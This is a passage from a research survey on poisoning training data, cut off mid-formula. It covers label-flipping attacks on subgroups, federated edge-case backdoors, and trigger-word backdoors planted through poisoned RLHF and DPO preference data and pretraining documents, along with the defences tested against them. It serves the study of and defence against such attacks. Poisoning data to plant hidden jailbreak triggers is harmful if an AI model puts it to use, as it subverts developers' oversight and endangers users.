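Jagielski and colleagues prove that no automatic defence against this attack can protect learners that decide *locally*, meaning that the answer for a group depends only on the training labels inside that group. In the proof, there are two possible labels, and the learner gives each group whichever label is more common there.

Suppose the training set has n examples in k separate groups. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. The attacker copies every example in it, gives each copy the opposite label and adds the copies to the data. Each example in the group now appears twice, with contradictory labels. The training set would look the same if the flipped labels were the genuine ones, so no algorithm that sees only the data can tell which labels are genuine. The correct and incorrect labels are tied, and one more wrong example would break the tie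 in the attacker's favour.

An attack therefore needs at most n/k examples. If the smallest group's true share of the data is α, the attack needs fewer than 2αn examples, with probability at least 1 − e^(−αn/2). Jagielski and colleagues consider 1,000 training examples in five groups, the smallest with a true share of 1%. The first formula gives an upper limit of 200 wrong examples, while the second gives a limit of 20, with a probability above 99%.

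Some simple methods, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, classify each input using only the training examples most similar to it. Neural networks seem to do this only in part, although Feldman's long-tail argument gives a reason to expect it for rare groups. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when mislabelled examples outnumbered correctly labelled ones by two to one.

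The proof also doesn't account for people who can check the data. A radiologist who looks at the disputed scans can judge which labels are right by using knowledge of tumours that isn't in the labels. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking models against a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, but whoever builds it has to know which groups might be attacked.

They also tested existing defences on real data. One, TRIM, trains a model, discards the examples the model fits worst, and repeats. Another, SEVER, discards examples that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. The researchers gave both defences the exact number of wrong examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, to four groups of faces when the attacker added twice as many wrong examples as right ones.

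| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely repaired the first group and slightly harmed the fourth. Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial data set to show how TRIM can backfire. The data set has three groups of 20 examples each, and the attacker adds 30 mislabeled examples to one group. The model then learns the wrong label for that group and fits the correctly labeled examples worst, so TRIM discards them. Any quality check that treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error has the same weakness once most of a group's labels are wrong.

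Two defences designed to find backdoors did no better. On the face data, activation clustering, which searches for odd clusters in a network's internal activity, found every wrong example. But it discarded 25.7% of the training set, and target damage fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8. Spectral signatures, which searches for statistical outliers in the same activity, found 45% of the wrong examples, and target damage rose to 29.0 points. On film reviews, neither method changed target damage by more than three points.

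### Why some groups are harder to damage

According to the proof, the smallest group is the easiest to attack. But Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found that a group's size poorly predicted how easily an attacker could damage it, at least for simple models.

They used linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of added examples that would make the model misclassify at least half of the group, and divided that number by the size of the clean training set. Their attacks were stronger than Jagielski's basic method because the attacker could design the added examples as well as choose their labels.

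On artificial data whose two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such data set, the hardest group illustrated required adding examples equal to 3.5% of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the amount required varied far more, from just over 5% to just under 36% in one data set. These amounts are much larger than the half a percent in Jagielski's experiments, probably because a linear classifier can't easily change its answer for one group alone. Moving the line to misclassify that group usually means misclassifying some of its neighbours too, and training on the untampered examples there counteracts the change.

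Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors of a group's vulnerability. The group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it and the clean model's loss on it (a finer measure of error) showed no strong relationship with vulnerability. The fourth compares the clean model with the best available model that gets at least half of the group wrong. If the second model fits the training data almost as well as the first, the group is easy to attack, because the attacker can change the model's answer for the group without making it much worse elsewhere.

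The same predictor worked on census data with 15,682 training examples, where the task was again to predict income. But differences between groups could be hard to foresee from their descriptions. Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. For women the census recorded as "not in family", the attack required adding about 1,100 examples, or 7% of the training set. For those recorded as "unmarried", it required only about 310, or 2%.

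A saboteur targeting a particular group might therefore pick a difficult one without knowing it. Finding the useful predictor requires training models on the data, which an engineer could do but an ordinary annotator couldn't.

In the census experiment, Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups of people who earned $50,000 or less. Even before any attack, the clean model misclassified at least half the people in 1,602 of these groups (37%). The researchers left those groups out of the analysis because an attacker would have had nothing to do. An investigator who finds a model failing on one group should therefore expect to find many such failures even without sabotage.

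Rose and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to more complex models. Larger networks appear to be easier to attack. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. They attribute this to larger models memorising more, and so treating small groups more independently of the rest of the data. Jagielski's film-review results are consistent with this finding. With twice as many wrong examples as right ones, the worst-hit group lost 20.3 points when the developer retrained only the last layers of the language model BERT, and 50.6 points when the developer retrained all of it.

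### Rare inputs in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. They send the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into the shared model without receiving the data. The cycle then repeats.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, showed that a few dishonest participants could use this arrangement to plant wrong answers for rare inputs. They also gave a formal definition of such inputs. A set of labelled examples is a *p-edge-case example set* if

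P(x) ≤ p for every example (x, y) in the set, for some small p > 0

where P(x) is the probability of meeting the input x. The labels y can be right or wrong. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect than rare ones.

Under this definition, an input only has to be rare, even if the usual rule handles it well. An honestly trained model would normally have classified these inputs correctly. Wang and colleagues call their attacks edge-case backdoors, although the attacker doesn't have to add a mark or code word to the input. An ordinary photograph of the right kind of aeroplane is enough to cause the error, so the attack has much in common with Jagielski's.

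They tried it on five tasks:

| Task | Rare inputs | Planted answer | Rare examples used for training | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | Southwest Airlines planes | truck | 784, made from 196 photographs | 200 |
| Reading digits | Sevens from old Swedish church records | one | 66 | 3,383 |
| Classifying larger photographs | People in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated label | 268, made from 67 photographs | 1,000 |
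| Judging the mood of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative | 200 | 1,948 |
| Predicting the next word | Sentences about Athens | an unflattering word | 100 | 80,000 |

Wang and colleagues report that the attacks worked on all these tasks when 0.5% to 1% of participants were dishonest. For the small photographs, that means one or two participants out of 200. Attackers who took part less often needed longer to succeed, but still did if training went on long enough.

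In the simplest version, the attacker changes only the local data and then trains normally. In stronger versions, the attacker also manipulates the update sent to the server. Only the simplest version is comparable to bad labelling, and it was easier to stop. A defence called Krum, which accepts only the update closest to the others, blocked it in tests on both small photographs and tweets. Multi-Krum, which accepts several updates, blocked it for photographs but not for tweets. Two other defences, one that limits the size of updates and one that averages them in a way that resists outliers, did not stop it.

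The attack also weakened when honest participants held some of the same rare examples with the correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested this with honest participants holding half of the rare examples and then 90%, and saw the effect both times on all five tasks. They still describe the attack as relatively strong when honest participants held half. Correct labels from other people can therefore undo some of the damage, but only if those people have seen the rare case.

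Krum succeeded, but it also rejected updates from honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest participants, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. In another test, an honest participant held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected this participant too, so the shared model did poorly on WOW planes.

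### Federated defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences do much better in experiments. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) tested a method called FeRA against several attacks, including the edge-case attack, on CIFAR-10 photographs. By default, 10% of the participants were dishonest. With no defence, the edge-case attack succeeded on 89.76% of its chosen inputs. The best-performing older defence, RLR, cut this to 2.84%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.14% to 77.75%. FeRA cut it to 0.94% and kept ordinary accuracy at 87.63%.

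Under Multi-Krum, the attack still succeeded 84.26% of the time, which seems to contradict Wang's result for photographs. The results probably differ because Obioma and colleagues let dishonest participants control the updates they sent as well as their data.

FeRA runs each participant's model on 64 images that the server holds. Responses from a model with a planted behaviour tend to vary less than those from an honest participant's model, because the planted behaviour has to survive many rounds of averaging. The server also checks for models that are too similar to one another and for inflated updates. It reduces the weight of suspects' updates to a tenth rather than excluding them, so an honest participant with odd data keeps some influence. The main results cover ordinary accuracy and attack success, neither of which would show whether the shared model still learned enough about that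 participant's rare cases.

Few developers would get this protection from standard software. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and 11 of them provide no defence against poisoning.

But Chen and colleagues also argue that most experiments exaggerate the danger. In many, 20% to 50% of participants are dishonest, or the same attackers take part in every round. In practice, a server often picks participants at random. They calculate that if it picks 10 out of 100 each round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four accomplices into a given round. They consider 1% to 10% a realistic share of dishonest participants. When they tested 15 attacks, including the edge-case attack, under more realistic conditions,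 the results became less stable and depended more on the data set. Several attacks that had looked strong either stopped working or visibly harmed the model's ordinary performance.

Not all researchers have adopted these assumptions. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes another defence, simulates 20 participants who all take part in every round, 30% of them malicious by default. A defence that works under those conditions has withstood more attackers than most real systems would face, but the attack success rates in such tests are a poor estimate of everyday risk.

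### How closely these attackers resemble an annotator

The attacker in Jagielski's experiments chooses what to add to the training data, while an annotator usually labels whatever comes up in the queue. The nearest equivalent among insiders is a contractor who writes questions and ideal answers for a chatbot, since that person creates examples. But the experiments used classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so they don't show how much damage such a contractor could do.

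Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who changes the labels of examples already in the data set, which more closely matches ordinary labelling. They prove that this attack also works against learners that decide locally, because changing more than half of a group's labels makes the wrong label the majority.

Changing existing labels takes fewer wrong labels than adding mislabelled examples, because each change also removes a right label. In a group of 126 correctly labelled scans, an attacker who can only add scans needs 126 wrong ones to make half the group's labels wrong, while an annotator needs to mislabel only 63. To match the lowest dose that Jagielski and colleagues tested, at which a third of the group's labels are wrong, the annotator would need to mislabel 42.

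As with omission, random assignment of work limits the damage. Even coordinated annotators with 5% of the work would see only about six of those scans, and mislabelling all six would leave the group about 95% correct. But a specialist who alone labels every scan of a rare tumour could easily mislabel 63 of them. The potential harm depends on the share of the group's labels that one person controls, so a developer who knows only that person's share of the whole data set can't estimate it.

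An annotator would also have to choose the target by eye. ClusterMatch's most vulnerable clusters come from a trained network's internal representations, which a person looking at scans one at a time cannot see. The annotator could therefore target only groups that share a visible feature, and the measured damage for those groups was generally smaller.

The dishonest participant in federated learning is more like a whole hospital, or the person in charge of its labels, than a single annotator. That person might control every label the hospital contributes, and because the scans never leave the building, no outside expert can check the labels against them. In a network of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the participants, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic. If no other hospital treats the rare tumour, none can contribute correct labels that would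 weaken the attack.

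## Experiments with dishonest raters of model answers

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually pick the better of two, so a dishonest rater can do damage by picking the worse one. In one experiment, tampering with 0.5% of the ratings was enough to distort a reward model's scores on prompts that contained a secret word, but changing the finished chatbot took about 5%. In this and the other experiments below, researchers simulated a dishonest rater by editing existing data.

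### How ratings change a model

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

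For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which makes the rater's recorded choice more probable.

Suppose a user asks about a rare drug interaction. Answer A warns of the danger, answer B doesn't, and the reward model already gives A a one-point lead. An honest label raises A's lead with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model still gives to B being the better answer, while a reversed label lowers the lead with a strength of 0.73. So once the model has started to learn the right answer, a wrong label has a stronger effect on it than a right one.

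If the data contain many similar pairs and a share q of their labels are reversed, the pushes from correct and reversed labels balance when A's lead is log((1 − q)/q). That lead is 2.9 points with 5% reversed, 1.4 points with 20%, and zero with 50%. The reward model therefore keeps ranking A, the good answer, first until half the labels for that kind of pair are wrong, but A's lead shrinks well before then.

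In the next stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, since without a penalty it tends to collapse into nonsense. If β is the strength of the penalty, training aims for

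π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

where π₀(y|x) is the chatbot's original probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is its new one. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, a one-point lead makes the better answer about seven times as likely as the other. If dishonest ratings turn that lead into a one-point deficit, the worse answer becomes seven times as likely.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the derivation. Solving the formula above for the score gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so that term cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the loss becomes

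−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

The chatbot's own probabilities replace the scores, and the developer can train the chatbot directly on the rated pairs, so a reversed label affects the chatbot itself.

### Misleading the reward model and the chatbot

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, ends each with a secret word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants to plant a backdoor that makes the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request containing that word.

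The experiments simulated dishonest raters using a public Anthropic data set of about 42,500 conversations rated for harmlessness, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer of two answers the higher score.

| Conversations altered | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
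| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 conversations altered, the reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score more than half the time when the secret word was present, but an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot was harder to change. After training with PPO, chatbots of both sizes became harmful in response to the secret word only when the attacker had altered at least 5% of the conversations, about 2,100. Their answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't choose or rate the answers the chatbot writes during PPO. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it, and more altered prompts give it more chances to do so.

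Altering 3% of the conversations was enough for the backdoor to work when the developer ran PPO for two passes instead of one, though the effect was weaker. It was also enough when every altered conversation was about the same harmful topic. The backdoor then worked well on that topic but had little effect on others, which is closer to what an edge-case saboteur would want. Because the 3% is a share of the whole data set, the attack still required well over a thousand conversations on one topic.

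Rando and Tramèr say the rates needed to change the chatbot are likely impractical. That depends on the size of the data set. A rater who handled 100 conversations a day could produce 2,100 in about a month, but would need years to supply 5% of a data set of a million conversations. The experiment also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts for both stages of training.

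Writing answers gives an attacker more power than rating them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs, equal to between 1% and 5% of the original data, containing answers that praised or criticised a chosen company or group. The resulting reward models scored such answers higher than the ones people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of comparisons, on average, while their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. In most experiments, one round of further training at least doubled how often the chatbot produced the planted kind of answer. Using separate data for the reward model and the chatbot reduced the effect. This attacker is more like an expert hired to write example answers than a rater.

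### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to mislead, and a well-informed attacker needs far fewer labels. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same Anthropic data and again paired a secret trigger with reversed labels. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In some runs they picked the conversations to alter at random. In others they first trained a model on the clean data and used it to find the conversations where reversing the label should have the most effect.

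The table shows how harmful GPT-4 judged the Llama 2 model's answers to be when the trigger was present, on a scale from 1 to 5, after five passes through the data.

| Conversations altered | Picked at random | Picked with the help of a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Carefully picking 0.5% of the conversations did about as much damage as picking 4% at random. A second measure compared the harmfulness of the same model's answers with and without the trigger. At 0.5%, the gap was 2.46 points with careful selection and 0.08 with random selection, so the damage from careful selection appeared mainly when the trigger was present.

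The low figure of 0.5% therefore depends on selection as well as on DPO, and an ordinary rater couldn't make that selection, because it requires the whole data set and a trained copy of the model. A copy of another model might not work, since the most influential conversations for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma had 22% of their most influential conversations in common.

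In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. In one attack, they altered 5% of the UltraFeedback data set. They added a short phrase to each prompt and swapped its two answers, so that the answer that was worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, counted as better. They favoured pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, since those swaps are harder to spot.

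When the phrase was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model. Honesty was much harder to damage and fell by no more than 12 points. Without the phrase, scores usually stayed within two points of a clean model's.

In the other attack, Fu and colleagues rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of another data set to mention a company or a political subject. When the trigger was present, the change raised the rate of such mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model and by less than one point in the least vulnerable. Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another.

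Fu and colleagues also varied the share of data that was altered, r, and measured how often the target appeared in answers, f. For one company and the model Llama 3 8B, the best fit was log f = 143.37r − 7.41. This formula suggests that small shares do little. The company would appear in about 0.06% of answers with clean data, 0.07% with 0.1% of the data altered, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%. Fu and colleagues, however, take the general pattern as a sign that even a tiny amount of altered data can have a large effect.

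### Reversing labels without a trigger

Edge-case sabotage needs no secret trigger phrase, so experiments without one are a better guide to it. These generally required more reversed labels than experiments with a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model harmful in general might require reversing as many as 25% of the labels (more than 10,000), even when they selected the most influential ones, and they call this impractical.

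A narrower aim is easier to achieve. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which would cost more for customers who pay by the word or token. Their method, RankPoison, searches a data set for pairs of answers whose reversal would reward length without much harm to safety. They applied it to 330,000 pairs, reversed 5% of the labels, and used the result to train a reward model and then a LLaMA chatbot with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they also reversed 5% at random from among the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

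| Measure | Clean data | Random reversals | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answers rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

These results all come from ordinary prompts. The attack changed the chatbot's style considerably but barely affected the reward model's accuracy on safety. Random reversals left that accuracy practically unchanged but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this.

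Wang and colleagues also used RankPoison to reverse 5% of labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the chatbot's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Length and punctuation vary across nearly every pair of answers, so an attacker has many more useful labels to choose from than for a rare medical topic. RankPoison also needs access to the whole data set, and with only 1% of labels reversed it lost its advantage over random reversals.

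Purely random mistakes do much less harm to a reward model's accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed, although the models became less confident. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, random reversals shrink the better answer's lead but don't put the worse one ahead.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured that lead directly. To halve the lead, Wu had to reverse 16% of labels at random for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers from a chatbot. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, but the scores the damaged model gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

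Wu reversed 30% of labels, either on the pairs where one answer was most clearly better or on the pairs where the answers were closest. Reversing the close calls did far more damage. It nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear cases left most of it intact, and it changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of comparisons, almost as many as reversing half the labels at random.

Close calls and edge cases only partly overlap. The drug-interaction question, for example, is rare, but any pharmacist would know that the warning is the better answer.

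An insider who runs the labelling or training software could more easily choose which labels to reverse than a rater could. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) simulates a training platform that reverses labels only on targeted examples. The researchers reversed between 25% and 100% of those labels and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Accuracy was lowest when they reversed all of them. The damaged models gave higher scores to the kind of text that clean models had learned to discourage.

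### How many reversals an attack needs

Two recent papers calculate how many labels an attacker would have to reverse if the attacker could do nothing else. Both begin with a simple type of model that combines a fixed list of each answer's numerical features using adjustable weights.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that for such a model, reversing one label in DPO changes the training signal by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. In the drug-interaction example, the honest label pushed A's lead up by 0.27 and the reversed one pushed it down by 0.73, a total change of 1. If A's lead had been two points, the pushes would have been 0.12 up and 0.88 down, again a change of 1.

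An attacker can therefore add up the effects of reversals in advance. If the model already had the behaviour the attacker wants, the honest labels would pull it back towards good behaviour with some total strength G. The reversals have to cancel that pull, and each can contribute at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) of them.

The number also depends on whether the reversals push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with K reversals can succeed if

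(G − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

where ε is the error the attacker will accept, B is the largest effect of any single reversal, and μ measures how closely aligned the effects of two reversals can be, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for perfectly aligned. Let G be 5, B be 1 and ε be 0. If μ is 1, the attacker needs at least 5 reversals. If μ is 0, the attacker needs at least 25. Several ratings about the same drug interaction probably push in similar directions, which would make a narrow attack cheaper than a broad one. More honest ratings on that interaction would generally increase G and make it dearer.

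These are minimum numbers, and there may be no set of reversals that achieves a given target. The smallest set that works is also very hard to compute in general. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on small samples of real preference data, for instance by reversing 7 labels out of 50, and chose each target so that a solution existed.

Kusaka and colleagues look for the fewest label reversals that produce a given result. In their simple model, labels affect training only through the sum, over all pairs, of the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Different sets of reversals can give the same sum. For example, reversing two labels where the answers differ by two units of politeness has the same effect as reversing four where they differ by one. A larger data set allows more of these substitutions, while a model with more features limits them.

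They applied this calculation to RankPoison attacks that reversed 5% of labels. On a data set of 160,800 pairs, the attacker needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals, or about 3.5% of labels in the best case. The reduction was 8% to 13% on 73,907 pairs, and there was none on 3,820 pairs. Some of these reductions also weakened the attack. In the best case, the increase in answer length fell by about half. The calculation requires the labelled data and knowledge of the reward model's features, neither of which a rater would normally have.

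*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) is more reassuring. It proves that a modified training method can recover the true scores and identify likely wrong labels under certain conditions, including that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the data set. Occasional sabotage by one person might meet that condition, but a workforce in which a steady 1% of raters are dishonest would not, because the number of dishonest ratings would grow as fast as the data set.

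Another defence is to reduce the influence of the labels that could do the most harm. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that the developer can guess K, the maximum number of reversed labels. Before training, the developer discards or gives less weight to the K pairs whose reversal would have the greatest effect, without trying to work out which labels are false. This limits the damage from any attack of that size but also loses honest information. The discarded pairs are those with the most dissimilar answers, and some may contain the only good example of how to handle a rare request.

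### Majority votes and specialist raters

In the Anthropic data that several of these studies used, one person wrote each prompt and chose between the answers, so nobody could outvote a dishonest rater. Suppose instead that three people rate each pair and the majority decides. On edge cases, each honest rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

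0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If one of the three raters recognises the better answer and always votes for the worse one, the majority is right only when both honest raters are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The group is then less reliable than a single honest rater. A careless rater who voted at random would do less damage, leaving the majority right 80% of the time.

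The same liar does less harm on easy cases. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the majority of three honest raters is right 99.3% of the time. Replacing one of them with a liar lowers this to 90.3%, a loss of 9 percentage points, compared with almost 26 on the edge cases.

More raters help, but not if several are dishonest:

| Raters per edge case | All honest | One always lies | Two always lie |
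|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |

Assuming that mistakes are independent is optimistic, since raters with the same inadequate guidelines may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case where honest raters always agree, three of them would be right only 80% of the time. But a single dishonest rater could never change the result, because the other two would always vote together.

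Sending difficult topics to specialists changes these odds. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 pairs in a data set concern a rare disease. If 1,000 raters share the work at random and each pair gets one rating, a rater handles on average half a disease pair, or 0.1% of them. If the developer sends all 500 to ten specialists, each handles 50, or 10%. Each specialist's share of the topic is a hundred times larger, but those 50 pairs are still only 0.05% of the whole data set.

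With three ratings per pair, each specialist votes on 30% of the disease pairs. The table shows how often the majority would be right across all 500 pairs.

| Who rates the disease pairs | Accuracy of honest raters | No liars | One liar | Two liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general raters | 80% | 89.6% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Ten specialists | 80% | 89.6% | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Ten specialists | 95% | 99.3% | 96.6% | 88.4% |

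If the specialists are no better than other raters, concentrating the work among them only adds risk. If they are right 95% of the time, ten specialists including one liar still produce better labels than 1,000 honest general raters, but a second liar cancels the advantage. Developers therefore need not stop using specialists because of this danger, which is greatest where only one or two people can judge a topic and nobody can outvote them.

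Even then, wrong labels would have to outnumber right ones to make the reward model score the worse answer higher, assuming it treats the disease as a separate subject. If each pair gets one rating and honest specialists are right 95% of the time, five of the ten specialists would have to lie about every pair they rated. One liar could be enough for a single complication that no other specialist rated.

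### Whether any study used real saboteurs

None of these studies recruited people to sabotage ratings. Rando and Tramèr explain that collecting new human ratings would have been too expensive, so they altered existing ones. Wang and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Kusaka and colleagues also changed existing data with software. So their results don't show whether a person could pick out by eye which ratings would be useful to reverse, or keep doing so for weeks.

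Wu ran an experiment with people, but the participants were honest and the researcher did the tampering. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In four trials per person, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

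This is weak evidence of how a dishonest rater would behave, but it is relevant to insiders with access to the stored ratings, who could reverse them after the raters had finished. Asking raters to look over and confirm their recorded choices would probably be a weak safeguard, at least when the page doesn't also show the other answer.

Ordinary disagreement would also make sabotage hard to detect. Wu's participants agreed with the Anthropic data set's labels only 56% of the time, and the researchers who built the data set agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If a rater who agreed 63% of the time reversed 5% of their choices at random, agreement would fall to just under 62%.

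Large errors in preference data have gone unnoticed for months even when no one was trying to hide them. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the data set that Fu and colleagues used for their label swaps. Correcting the scores changed which answer counted as better in nearly half of all examples. No one noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

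## Two tests of how few bad documents change a language model

A study from October 2025 found that about 250 documents planted a behaviour in models of every size tested, however much clean text the models also trained on. The share of the data that an attacker alters, which most poisoning experiments report, can therefore be the wrong measure. Language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, so if an attack required even 0.1% of them, one person could not write enough in a lifetime. Another 2025 study found more harmful medical answers when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data.

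Both results make a single contributor look more dangerous. But neither study tested neglected edge cases, and an edge case usually has honest examples that compete with the bad ones.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio of training data to model size, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. To separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model, they also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

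The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to write gibberish after a particular string of characters, the trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

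The researchers measured the effect by having the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the resulting text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | 250 documents as a share of the text |
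|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked equally well. Ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not train the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any effect of the smaller poisoned share.

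The researchers found the same pattern for a subtler behaviour. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned examples in the training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The number 250 is not a general threshold. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250, and other behaviours may need more.

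### What a fixed count means for one contributor

Few annotators write pre-training text, but many contractors write examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but say that how feasible this is has been less well studied.

In their main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a public chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The data contained ordinary questions and answers, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

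s = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

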